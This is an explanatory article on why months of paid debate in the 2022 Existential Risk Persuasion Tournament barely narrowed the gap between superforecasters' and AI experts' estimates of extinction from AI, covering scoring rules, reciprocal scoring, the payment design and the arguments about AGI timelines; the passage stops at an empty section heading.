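# Why Paid Debate Did Not Close the Gap on AI Risk in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

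## Forecasting tournaments and the problem of questions that resolve in 2100

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, and 80 experts in fields that bear on human survival. Participants estimated the chances of disaster from artificial intelligence (AI) and other causes, then debated for four months, with money offered for persuasive reasoning. Their views on AI barely changed, and the experts' typical estimate of the risk of extinction from AI stayed about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's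 views. In *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) called this failure to converge the most puzzling scientific question the tournament raised.

In the XPT, forecasters gave separate probabilities that a particular cause, such as AI, would lead to extinction or to catastrophe. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and first author of the tournament's report, defined both terms in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. *Extinction* means the end of the human species by a given date, such as 2100, and *catastrophe* means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within a five-year period.

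A group's *median* is the middle forecast when all its members' forecasts are put in order, so a few answers of 90% don't raise it the way they would raise an average. *Odds* compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. When probabilities are small, odds show the size of a disagreement better than percentage points do. Going from 0.1% to 1% and going from 50% to 50.9% are both increases of 0.9 percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by about ten and the second hardly changes them.

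### Superforecasters and the Good Judgment Project

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had scored political predictions for decades before the XPT. Between 1987 and 2003 he collected forecasts from various experts. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that many of these experts did worse than random guessing and that simple algorithms beat all of them.

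People forecast better in Tetlock's next tournament. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, had five teams compete on hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitics. Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. Each year they named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and grouped them into teams for the following year. About 70% kept the status from one year to the next, compared with the roughly 2% expected if it depended on luck alone.

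The project relied on a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. IARPA used the Brier score, which measures squared error. For a yes-or-no question it equals 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, she scores 0.18 when it happens and 0.98 when it does not, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If she exaggerates to 90%, she scores 0.02 or 1.62, and her expected score rises to 0.50. Reporting 50% also gives 0.50. In general, reporting a probability that differs from her belief raises her expected score by twice the square of the difference.

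*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that over four years and more than 400 questions, the project's average Brier scores, where lower is better, were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, which included a control group and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with classified information. It also reports that in the tournament's second year, the best superforecaster scored 0.14, while giving every answer an equal chance would have scored about 0.53.

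Most of IARPA's questions resolved more than a month but less than a year ahead. IARPA picked questions for which a reasonable answer fell between 10% and 90%, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Superforecasters' predictions 300 days out were more accurate than ordinary volunteers' predictions 100 days out. Kokotajlo noted that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead, but much less so at five, ten or twenty. He found no direct evidence in the project about long-range questions on advanced AI, but he thought forecasting skills were probably general, since people who did well on some of a fairly diverse set of questions tended to do well on others.

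### Why the method fails for extinction by 2100

A Brier score can be calculated only once the outcome is known. Most participants will be dead before a question about 2100 resolves, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compute the score. Participants who will not live to collect a reward for accuracy have no reason to work hard for it, and they cannot learn from their errors because they will never see them.

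Forecasts of rare events would be hard to judge even if the questions resolved quickly. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 4% and a forecaster reports 0.5%, an eightfold error. Her expected Brier penalty rises by 2 × 0.035², or about 0.0025, which is roughly a thirtieth of the penalty for exaggerating from 70% to 90% in the example above. A single outcome would also reveal little, because survival is likely under either estimate. A hundred independent threats of this kind would produce an average of four disasters if 4% were right and 0.5 if 0.5% were right. An observer could detect that difference, but there is no historical record of a hundred comparable chances of extinction.

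Tetlock and colleagues granted much of this in a reply to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who had attacked forecasting tournaments as useless for extreme events. They conceded that there were sound statistical reasons to expect the gains from superforecasting methods to shrink towards zero as events became rarer, and added that nobody had tested where that decline began. They also acknowledged the sceptics' point that it might take centuries to find out who was well calibrated on such risks, meaning that the events they gave a 1% chance happened about 1% of the time. But they argued that societies cannot guard against every conceivable threat at once, and that choosing among threats requires probability judgments, whether or not anyone writes them down.

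### Predicting other forecasters in place of the truth

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which appeared three months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed keeping conventional scoring for short-run questions that might serve as early warnings. For rare events they preferred a logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, whereas the Brier penalty cannot exceed 2. They rejected proposals to penalize underestimates of extinction risk more than overestimates, because rewarding distorted forecasts would damage the field's credibility. Policymakers could decide afterwards how much more weight to give a missed threat than a false alarm.

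For questions that could not be resolved in a timely way, the plan relied on *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. An organiser divides skilled people into two teams, and each person predicts the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, and forecasters get feedback on a question about 2100 within days.

Rewarding forecasters for matching one another can elicit accurate forecasts if everybody expects everybody else to aim for accuracy, because the most accurate answer is then the natural one to agree on. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* gives this intuition, and *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) makes the argument formally. In the paper's example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if all three answers match.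 They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, since nobody gains by deviating alone, but the first two are worthless to the organiser. If the forecasters know that at least one of them always does the work, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer, then only the careful answer can win.

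The same paper offers a more general model. Each forecaster pays a cost for effort and receives an estimate of the true value θ that is unbiased, and more precise the harder she works. Her payoff from reporting f is

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where f̄ is the average of the other forecasts, α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the size of the prize for matching others, and C(e) is the cost of effort e. Her best report is a weighted average of two quantities, her estimate of the truth and her estimate of what others will say, with weights α/(α + π) and π/(α + π). In the model these coincide. Everyone draws unbiased evidence about one truth, so her best guess about the others is also her best guess about the world. She reports what she believes, and a bigger prize buys more effort and hence better forecasts.

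The method rewards a forecaster for reporting her true belief only if she expects the others to report the same number. Suppose she believes a risk is 1% but expects the others to say 9%. If she gives equal weight to truth and the prize, her best report is 5%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recognised that the method works only if each team believes the other is seeking the truth, and that forecasters could rely on stereotypes about the other side's views instead of thinking hard about the question. To guard against this, they filled the teams with superforecasters, whose opinions on a given subject are hard to guess in advance. This helps less when one side consists of people known for working on AI risk, because a superforecaster can predict that they will give a high number without studying their arguments.

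Specialist knowledge raises a related problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should leave it out of her answer if the other team will never see it. The proposed remedy was large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for a fact that anyone might come across, but it is less clear whether it works for judgment that takes years of technical training to acquire.

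Asking for both quantities separately avoids the compromise answer of 5%. In this method, called "shadowing" in the plan, forecasters give their own probability for a distant event and also predict the other team's. But the prize then depends on the prediction of the other team's probability, and the forecast of the event itself again cannot be checked against an outcome within the forecaster's lifetime.

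### What the early tests supported

Karger, Monrad and colleagues ran two studies of reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' estimates, before anyone applied it to extinction. In June 2021 they had 1,284 people from an online panel forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices, COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in Sydney. Some could win $100 for a good Brier score, others could win it for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win only by lottery. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, Brier scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring, at −0.61 against −0.51. Rewarding people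 for matching superforecasters therefore worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy, on forecasts that looked less than four weeks ahead and concerned quantities with ample published data.

The other study used questions that nobody could ever resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams had no contact, and each member earned more for estimates close to the other team's median. Their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 matched closely, with a correlation of 0.83 on a scale where 1 means identical order. The baseline forecasts, which could be checked against actual deaths, were poor. The pooled median was 280,000 deaths for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021, but almost 379,000 people died in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine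 months of 2021. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

The teams' agreement is therefore weak evidence that their forecasts were accurate. It is an even weaker guide to the XPT, because both teams came from the same pool of successful forecasters. Neither study set two groups with different training and openly opposed views against each other.

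### Scoring explanations, and the hope of agreement

Numbers alone rarely change minds, so Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also wanted to reward good rationales, the written explanations that accompany forecasts. They proposed having judges rate rationales for creativity and accuracy, and they defined a score for persuasion. The score is the squared error of a reader's forecast before reading the rationale minus the squared error afterwards, averaged over all readers. If a rationale moves a reader from 10% to 30% and the event happens, its author earns 0.81 − 0.49 = 0.32. If the event does not happen, the author loses 0.08 for having misled the reader. The score cannot be calculated until the outcome is known, so on extinction by 2100 an organiser can measure whether an argument moved people but not whether it moved them closer to the truth.

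The case for bringing specialists and generalists together was that each group had something the other lacked. FRI's announcement of the results, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, described them as groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". The 2022 plan predicted that superforecasters would forecast better and that specialists would know better which warning signs to watch. It also predicted that specialists would be too quick to see the events their own theories foretold. In Tetlock's earlier research, accuracy had fallen fastest among experts committed to one big idea who made five-year forecasts within their own field, and he suspected that the long wait for feedback had emboldened them. Reciprocal scoring might restrain that habit by providing quick scores, while written rationales would give the generalists technical knowledge. Where large gaps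 remained, each group was to ask what the other knew that it did not.

The plan also sketched how such a gap might close. In its example, two factions dispute whether scientists should publish research that could help terrorists. One puts the chance that attackers will outpace defenders at 1 in 1,000, and the other puts it at 999 in 1,000. Each tries to predict what the other would expect an elite panel of truth-seeking scientists to conclude. According to the plan, the two should in theory converge on the facts, and if they also share values, they should then agree on policy. The plan acknowledged that real disputes would be messier, with facts and values harder to separate, and warned elsewhere that teams that did agree might share a misconception.

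## How the 2022 tournament ran and what it paid for

In the summer of 2021, several months before they published this plan, Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant to run the tournament. As Karger told 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his estimates of the main threats to humanity. Many people cited the table, although it gave one person's judgment on several fields. COVID-19 had also drawn attention to pandemics, and some people claimed to have seen such a catastrophe coming. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what a large group of people thought about long-term risks but couldn't find one.

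The organisers also expected debate to lead forecasters to learn from one another's arguments and eventually arrive at similar probabilities, Avital Morris explained in a post written with FRI after the tournament.

### The questions

FRI spent about six months writing definitions. Karger had found that earlier writers used "AI risk" for anything from AI annoying people to AI wiping out humanity, so two people who quoted different probabilities might not disagree. The tournament's definition of an existential catastrophe caused by AI ran to about three pages. FRI defined extinction as the end of the human species or a fall in the world's population below 5,000, and asked for the probability that AI would cause it by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

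Participants still found gaps in the question definitions. FRI asked about extinction from causes other than human activity, such as asteroids, and one superforecaster initially put this risk at 0.01% by 2100. Somebody then suggested alien invasion as a possible cause. After some delay, the organisers confirmed that aliens would count, and the superforecaster raised the estimate to 2%. This 200-fold increase came mostly from learning what the question covered.

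The tournament had 59 questions. Everyone had to answer the central ones about extinction and catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also gave each participant a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on subjects such as the cost of the largest AI experiment, and invited them to answer more if they wished. Some people answered everything, but most did not. About 160 people answered the compulsory question on the risk of extinction from AI, while only 40 forecast the most computing power anyone would use in an AI experiment, a question that was optional for most participants. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, FRI's later review of the short-run forecasts, gives the total as 172 questions. The higher figure probably counts each target date separately, so that AI extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100 makes three questions.

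FRI left some biological questions out of the main tournament because its funders worried about information hazards (true information that could help someone do harm). According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with FRI, participants estimated the risk of extinction from natural and engineered pathogens in a single survey afterwards, without the months of debate. The main tournament did cover whether a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and Clancy (2024) used those forecasts in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*.

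### Recruiting and screening the experts

FRI wrote to organisations working on existential risk, to university departments and to research labs in universities and companies. It also advertised on blogs and Twitter and asked professional contacts to pass the invitation on. People who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, could apply if they could commit at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. FRI promised participants a training module that had improved forecasting accuracy in a randomised trial. Applicants filled in a survey by 13 May 2022. Ten of them would win $2,000 each, with better odds for those who did well on forecasting questions in the survey.

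About 500 people applied. Two analysts, working independently, classified them by publication record and work history, and where the two disagreed a third person settled the matter after a group discussion. FRI then offered places to those with the most expertise. It chose 80, or roughly one applicant in six:

| Field | Experts |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 32 |
| Long-run risks to humanity in general | 15 |
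| Biological risks | 12 |
| Nuclear risks | 12 |
| Climate change | 9 |

AI specialists were the largest group because FRI tried to match the number of experts in each field to the number of questions about it. The 80 experts ranged from well-published AI researchers at leading labs to graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists at think tanks. On a question about AI, FRI treated only the AI specialists as domain experts and reported the other experts' forecasts separately. Karger called the whole group a convenience sample because its members were people willing to spend four months on the project.

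### Four stages, from private forecasts to exchanges between teams

In the first stage, participants worked alone, entering and explaining their probabilities before they could see anyone else's answers. These private forecasts show what people thought before the debate began, so any measurement of persuasion depends on them. Karger acknowledged that FRI had spread participants over so many shorter-run questions that too few people gave both an early and a late answer to measure convergence on those questions. The organisers could measure it on the compulsory questions about extinction and catastrophe.

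In the second stage, superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts worked in teams drawn from all five expert groups. An AI researcher might therefore argue with specialists in nuclear weapons and climate change. Team members discussed the questions in writing on an online forum, where FRI required them to post a certain amount, and then revised their forecasts.

In the third stage, FRI merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the two sides debated and revised their forecasts again. The organisers hoped this debate would bring opinions together, but by then participants had been at work for months. FRI also no longer required them to post on the forum, so a superforecaster could finish the stage without answering any argument from an AI expert. One participant wondered whether spending so long with their own group had made people loyal to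 their first team, and therefore stubborn.

In the fourth stage, each team summarized the main arguments its members had made for higher and lower forecasts. Teams then read one another's summaries and forecasts, and everyone could revise their own forecasts one last time. Each participant had dealt with only a small fraction of the 169, so the exchange gave them access to the views of people they had never met. One superforecaster found the exchange nearly useless because other teams rarely thought of anything important that the superforecaster's own team had missed. If that experience was typical, most participants had already seen the main arguments before they read the summaries.

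By the time forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, the team discussions had lasted nearly three months and participants had written more than five million words. On the platform, people had to click through many pages to find new comments, and they often accidentally hid their own forecasts from teammates by entering things in the wrong order. Almost all discussion took place in comment threads, where a reply might arrive long after the question. One participant doubted that written threads could handle such a complicated subject and wanted to set up calls to examine the assumptions behind a disagreement.

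### What FRI paid for

The advertisement offered $2,000 to $10,000 per person, depending on engagement and accuracy. For someone who worked the minimum three hours a week, that comes to $42 to $56 an hour at the low end and $208 to $278 at the high end. Part of the money rewarded continued participation, and FRI tied the rest to three kinds of performance.

FRI paid for accuracy on questions about dates up to 2030. It set aside grant money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, and calculated them with a proper scoring rule.

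Even for a date as close as 2030, a forecaster can collect a bonus only if people are still alive, so the most profitable forecast of extinction is zero, whatever she believes. This distortion was far too small to matter. AI experts' median forecast of extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, and under a Brier score, a forecaster who reported that figure instead of zero would lose less than a ten-millionth of a point.

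For later dates, FRI asked each participant for her own probability and for predictions of what superforecasters and experts in the field would say. It paid only for the two predictions. Each earned more the closer it came to the actual forecasts of superforecasters or experts she had not worked with, so she could not look up the answer or bargain with her teammates over it.

FRI also gave prizes for good rationales and rewarded comments that influenced other participants. According to its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it wanted to encourage explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

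| What a participant submitted | What determined the payment | Could changing one's own mind raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for a date up to 2030 | Closeness to the actual outcome | Yes, if the new forecast was nearer the outcome |
| Own forecast for a later date | No payment | No |
| Predictions of the two groups' forecasts for a later date | Closeness to what those groups said | No, unless it also changed her view of what they would say |
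| Rationales and comments | Their quality and their influence on others | No |

### Full pay without a change of mind

Suppose a superforecaster thinks there is a 0.4% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. She predicts that other superforecasters will also say 0.4% and that AI experts will say 3%. A simple version of the payment for her two predictions is

B − k[(s − S)² + (x − X)²]

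where B is the full bonus, s is her prediction for superforecasters and S is their actual median, x is her prediction for AI experts and X is theirs, and k sets the cost of an error. If the medians turn out to be 0.4% and 3%, both errors are zero and she receives B.

Suppose the experts convince her during the third stage. She raises her own forecast from 0.4% to 3% but keeps her predictions of the two groups' forecasts the same, because one changed forecast hardly affects a median. She still receives B, because the formula includes neither her own forecast nor the true risk of extinction.

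The same holds for an AI expert who believes 3% and correctly predicts that superforecasters will say 0.4%. If all 169 participants had predicted both groups perfectly, FRI would have paid each of them the full bonus even though the groups' estimates still differed by more than a factor of seven. An expert who wrongly assumed that superforecasters had moved to 2% would have earned less than one who predicted 0.4%. Some participants did make this kind of error, as Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

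These payments rewarded participants for understanding their opponents only in a narrow sense, since a superforecaster could guess 3% from the AI specialists' reputation alone. The 2022 tournament did not require each side to show that it fully understood the other's main arguments before replying to them. Morris said FRI wanted this when it designed later studies. One way to show such understanding is an ideological Turing test, in which a person presents an opponent's case and passes if judges cannot tell her from someone who believes it.

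Superforecasters were better overall than experts at predicting the two groups' forecasts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar pointed out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their higher scores may reflect knowing one another more than good judgment.

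The prizes for rationales and comments rewarded persuasion, but they went only to the writer. A reader who recognised a good argument and changed her forecast for 2100 earned nothing for it. She also couldn't profit from persuading her teammates to accept her predictions, because FRI compared those predictions with other people's forecasts. This rule prevented collusion, but it also gave participants who didn't care about the rationale prizes no financial reason to persuade anyone about 2100.

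Karger and his co-authors wrote in their 2023 report that the tournament was meant to encourage updating, among other things. The money did encourage it on short-run questions. A participant who heard a good argument about the cost of AI experiments and moved her forecast towards the eventual figure could expect a larger bonus. She had no such financial incentive to be accurate about extinction by 2100, only her own wish to be right.

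The advantage of offering no prize for a participant's own forecast was that she had no reason to shade it towards what she expected others to say. But in the model of reciprocal scoring described earlier, the prize also makes a forecaster work harder, so FRI had removed a reason to work on the forecast too. She might still learn something useful about AI while trying to work out what the experts would say.

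Karger said that the report concentrated on participants' own beliefs, and that for distant dates those beliefs were "unincentivised". In this respect, the forecasts of extinction by 2100 are much like answers to an ordinary survey, although participants had spent far longer on the question and had heard objections to their views. Hadshar and Clancy described the incentives less exactly. Hadshar wrote that FRI used reciprocal scoring to encourage accurate long-run forecasts, and described the results as the first incentivised public forecasts of AI risk from superforecasters. Clancy called the tournament's forecasts the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes, partly because participants had incentives to do well.

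### Did matching the median reward groupthink?

After the tournament, one superforecaster objected that scoring people against the median of other participants gave them an incentive for groupthink and might have discouraged them from using evidence that is hard to put into words or to check.

Karger accepted that the choice of group matters. If he asked people to predict a random New Yorker's view on a complicated subject, their best answer might be 50%, whatever they knew themselves. FRI instead asked them to predict the views of accurate forecasters and specialists, hoping they would have to think about the subject as those people did, but the strength of this reply depends on the groups chosen.

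Asking for three separate numbers is a better defence, because a participant who wanted the prize could give the conventional answers as her predictions of the two groups and still report her honest view as the third number. There was also no single median to follow. The superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%, so a compromise of about 1.7% would have missed each by about 1.3 percentage points.

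But the defence assumes that participants understood the rule. The superforecaster who raised the objection remembered a different rule, which compared a person's own forecast with the median of other participants' forecasts. Anyone who believed this during the tournament had a reason to move their forecast towards the median, even though FRI would not have paid them for it.

The same superforecaster also doubted that the incentives were strong enough to override an honest interest in accuracy. The advertised pay supports this doubt. The highest amount was $8,000 more than the lowest, and some of that difference depended on engagement. If FRI had spread all $8,000 evenly over the 172 questions in its later count, each would have been worth about $47. Many participants answered fewer questions, so a single answer might have been worth more to them, but probably not enough to make someone with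 a settled view on human extinction misreport it.

If $47 was too little to make people misstate their beliefs, it was also too little to make them examine those beliefs much more closely. The superforecaster conceded that dogmatism might have prevailed instead of an honest search for the truth. The payments could keep people participating and reward them for knowing what others thought, but a participant who had made up her mind about AI before June 2022 would lose no money by leaving her forecast on the 2100 question unchanged.

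## What the two groups forecast and argued about AI, and how little moved

The eightfold gap on extinction from AI was part of a wider disagreement about how dangerous the century would be. Experts put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% and the chance of catastrophe at 20%, Karger told 80,000 Hours. Superforecasters put them at 1% and 9%.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds |
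|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2.5 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6.3 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 6.3 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Extinction from non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.0043% | under 0.001 | 0.9 |

The expert medians for total risk include forecasts from experts in every field, while those for AI and nuclear weapons include only forecasts from specialists in those subjects. Just 29 AI experts answered the question on extinction from AI, compared with 88 superforecasters.

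*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, of the three main subjects, AI divided the groups most in percentage points, followed by pathogens and then nuclear war. As a ratio, though, the gap on nuclear extinction was almost as wide as the gap on AI. The groups agreed almost exactly on asteroids and other causes outside human control. Karger had wondered whether experts would be more worried about everything, and he took this agreement as evidence against that. Specialists gave no higher numbers than generalists where forecasters could start from a historical rate, as with asteroid impacts. But across the other subjects, people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the rest.

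Superforecasters also considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median for AI extinction by their median for AI catastrophe gives about 18%, which is roughly the chance they saw of an AI catastrophe killing everyone. The same calculation gives 25% for AI experts. A ratio of two medians only approximates what any one person believed, but the two figures are fairly close, so most of the disagreement was about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people at all.

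Superforecasters also expected the danger to come later than AI experts did. In the medians Hadshar reports, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.02% and superforecasters put it at 0.0001%, a 200-fold difference. The figures for 2050 were 1.1% and 0.03%, about 37-fold apart, and by 2100 the difference was eightfold. Superforecasters placed more than nine-tenths of the century's risk after 2050, compared with a little under two-thirds for AI experts.

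AI experts and superforecasters disagreed less among participants who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts. In the top fifth on this skill, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24% for AI experts and 0.088% for superforecasters. These medians were less than threefold apart, and both were lower than either group's overall median. But that top fifth contained only five AI experts, and nobody knows whether skill at predicting other people's forecasts carries over to predicting events 78 years away.

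The groups were closer still on spending. FRI asked participants before and after the tournament how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, assign 100 new researchers, and spend $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet working on catastrophic risk. AI received the largest share each time, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk. A superforecaster who put AI extinction below 1% could still think the next dollar should go to AI, perhaps because so few people were already working on it.

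### How far opinion moved

In their private first-stage forecasts, AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 0.5%.

| | First stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts' median | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| AI experts' odds | 0.0638 | 0.0309 |
| Superforecasters' odds | 0.00503 | 0.00381 |
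| Ratio of odds | 12.7 | 8.1 |

The gap between the two groups roughly halved in percentage points, but the ratio of their odds fell only from about 13 to about 8. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, the groups closed less than a fifth of the gap. Karger said that the ratio went from perhaps tenfold to tenfold, and that anyone who cared only about ratios would see little convergence.

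The fall in percentage points exaggerates how much the two groups converged. If everyone in both groups had halved their forecast for some shared reason, such as a fresh look at how hard it would be to kill all but 5,000 people, the medians would have gone from 6% and 0.5% to 3% and 0.25%. The gap would have shrunk from 5.5 points to 2.75, almost exactly as it did, but one group would still have thought extinction about twelve times as likely as the other did.

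For cost-benefit analysis, the ratio between the two groups' forecasts matters most. A government that multiplies the probability of extinction by the harm it would do gets an expected harm about eight times as large if it uses the AI experts' forecast instead of the superforecasters'. Percentage points are more useful if the aim is to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below a ceiling, such as 5%. If the AI experts' forecast of 12% is right, the risk would have to be cut by more than half, while the superforecasters' forecast of 2.13% is already below the ceiling.

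Both groups lowered their forecasts. The AI experts came down 3 percentage points, towards the superforecasters, who themselves came down 0.12 points and so kept the gap slightly wider. If the superforecasters had stayed at 0.5%, the ratio of the two groups' odds would have ended near 6. After months of hearing the AI experts' arguments, the typical superforecaster was slightly less worried than before.

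It is less clear that the superforecasters persuaded the experts. Karger thought persuasion might explain the fall in the experts' median forecast, but he also suggested that news during the tournament could have reassured them, as more people turned their attention to AI safety. Dropout could also explain the fall, because a median can drop when worried people leave, even if nobody changes their mind.

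Karger was cautious about the statistics too. The p-value for the convergence was below 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce a change that large less than one time in 20. But the calculation treated every forecast as independent, and the forecasters had spent months in teams reading one another's arguments. If 30 experts sat on six teams of five, and the changes made by teammates had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide only as much information as 30 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 10 independent experts. A result that is barely significant with 30 independent experts could easily not be significant with ten. Karger did not want to put much weight on the result either way, and said there "wasn't that much convergence".

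He also saw the gaps narrow somewhat on AI extinction by 2050 and on extinction from all causes, though these gaps stayed large too. FRI reported in its announcement that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Superforecasters' forecasts converged on one AI question, which asked when advanced AI would arrive. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the standard deviation of their forecasts fell by 38% over the tournament, while it rose by 35% among AI experts. Only nine AI experts answered that question, so one or two people could have produced the rise, but the fall among more than 30 superforecasters is less likely to be due to so few. It suggests that discussion drew superforecasters towards their own group's view, at least on that question.

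### When advanced AI would arrive

FRI's researchers condensed the summaries that teams had written in the fourth stage. The teams' summaries sorted arguments by whether they supported a higher or a lower forecast, so readers often cannot tell whether a superforecaster or an expert made a given point. Karger warned that the condensed version reflects what the researchers understood of a very long discussion. Hadshar found a few arguments that teams had listed on the wrong side.

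The worried participants began with recent progress. By the summer of 2022, language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic without being programmed to, and other systems could write working code and turn descriptions into pictures. One team argued that most machine learning researchers ten years earlier would have thought any of these very unlikely by 2022. After such surprises, the team said, only someone very confident in their own theory of intelligence could insist that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was far away. Some participants added the *scaling hypothesis*, the claim that more computing power and data would be enough to reach AGI without new theoretical ideas.

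The sceptics replied that this extrapolated a few years of rapid progress across a century. They argued that earlier approaches to AI had also advanced quickly before running into limits, and that nobody can tell from an exponential curve when growth will slow. They pointed to driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work. They also expected a shortage of training data, since nobody has digitised most human behaviour, and thought spending on computing power could not keep growing as it had. Some doubted that skill at separate tasks would ever add up to general ability.

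The other side answered that last doubt by pointing to Gato, a DeepMind system that performed many different kinds of task with a single model. They also argued that an obstacle would have to hold for the rest of the century to keep the risk low, since AI developers needed to get past it only once.

The two groups forecast fairly similar dates for advanced AI, with a median of 2046 among AI experts and 2060 among superforecasters. The ranges that each group considered 90% likely overlapped heavily, running from 2029 to 2100 for the AI experts and from 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters. FRI defined advanced AI as a single system that could pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, answer questions well in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.

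FRI's survey after the tournament allows a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement came from timing. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that transformed the world as profoundly. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and AI experts gave it 20%. Asked to assume that AGI had arrived by then, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and AI experts put it at 6%. Multiplying the two steps gives

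- superforecasters: 0.13 × 0.01 = 0.13%
- AI experts: 0.20 × 0.06 = 1.2%

The two groups' products differ by a factor of about nine, as did the tournament forecasts of the people who answered the survey (0.225% and 2%). Disagreement about when AGI would arrive accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and disagreement about what would follow accounts for a factor of 6. This calculation is rough, because multiplying medians is inexact and the survey did not use the tournament's careful definition of extinction. Still, it implies that most of the groups' disagreement would have remained even if they had agreed on when AGI would arrive.

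One superforecaster, quoted in the comments on Hadshar's post, guessed that about half of the disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. This guess is compatible with the survey if the groups imagined AGI with very different abilities.

Economic growth gives a less reliable measure of the same disagreement. FRI asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, far faster than it ever has. AI experts put the chance at 25% and superforecasters at just under 3%, and Karger called this one of the strongest disagreements outside the risk questions. But the 25% came from five people. When 23 AI experts answered the question in the later survey, their median was 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. In that survey the AI experts also gave such growth a 15% chance by 2070, which is inconsistent with a 5% chance by 2100.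 Some of the apparent disagreement about AI may come from small samples and hurried answers.

### The record of failed predictions

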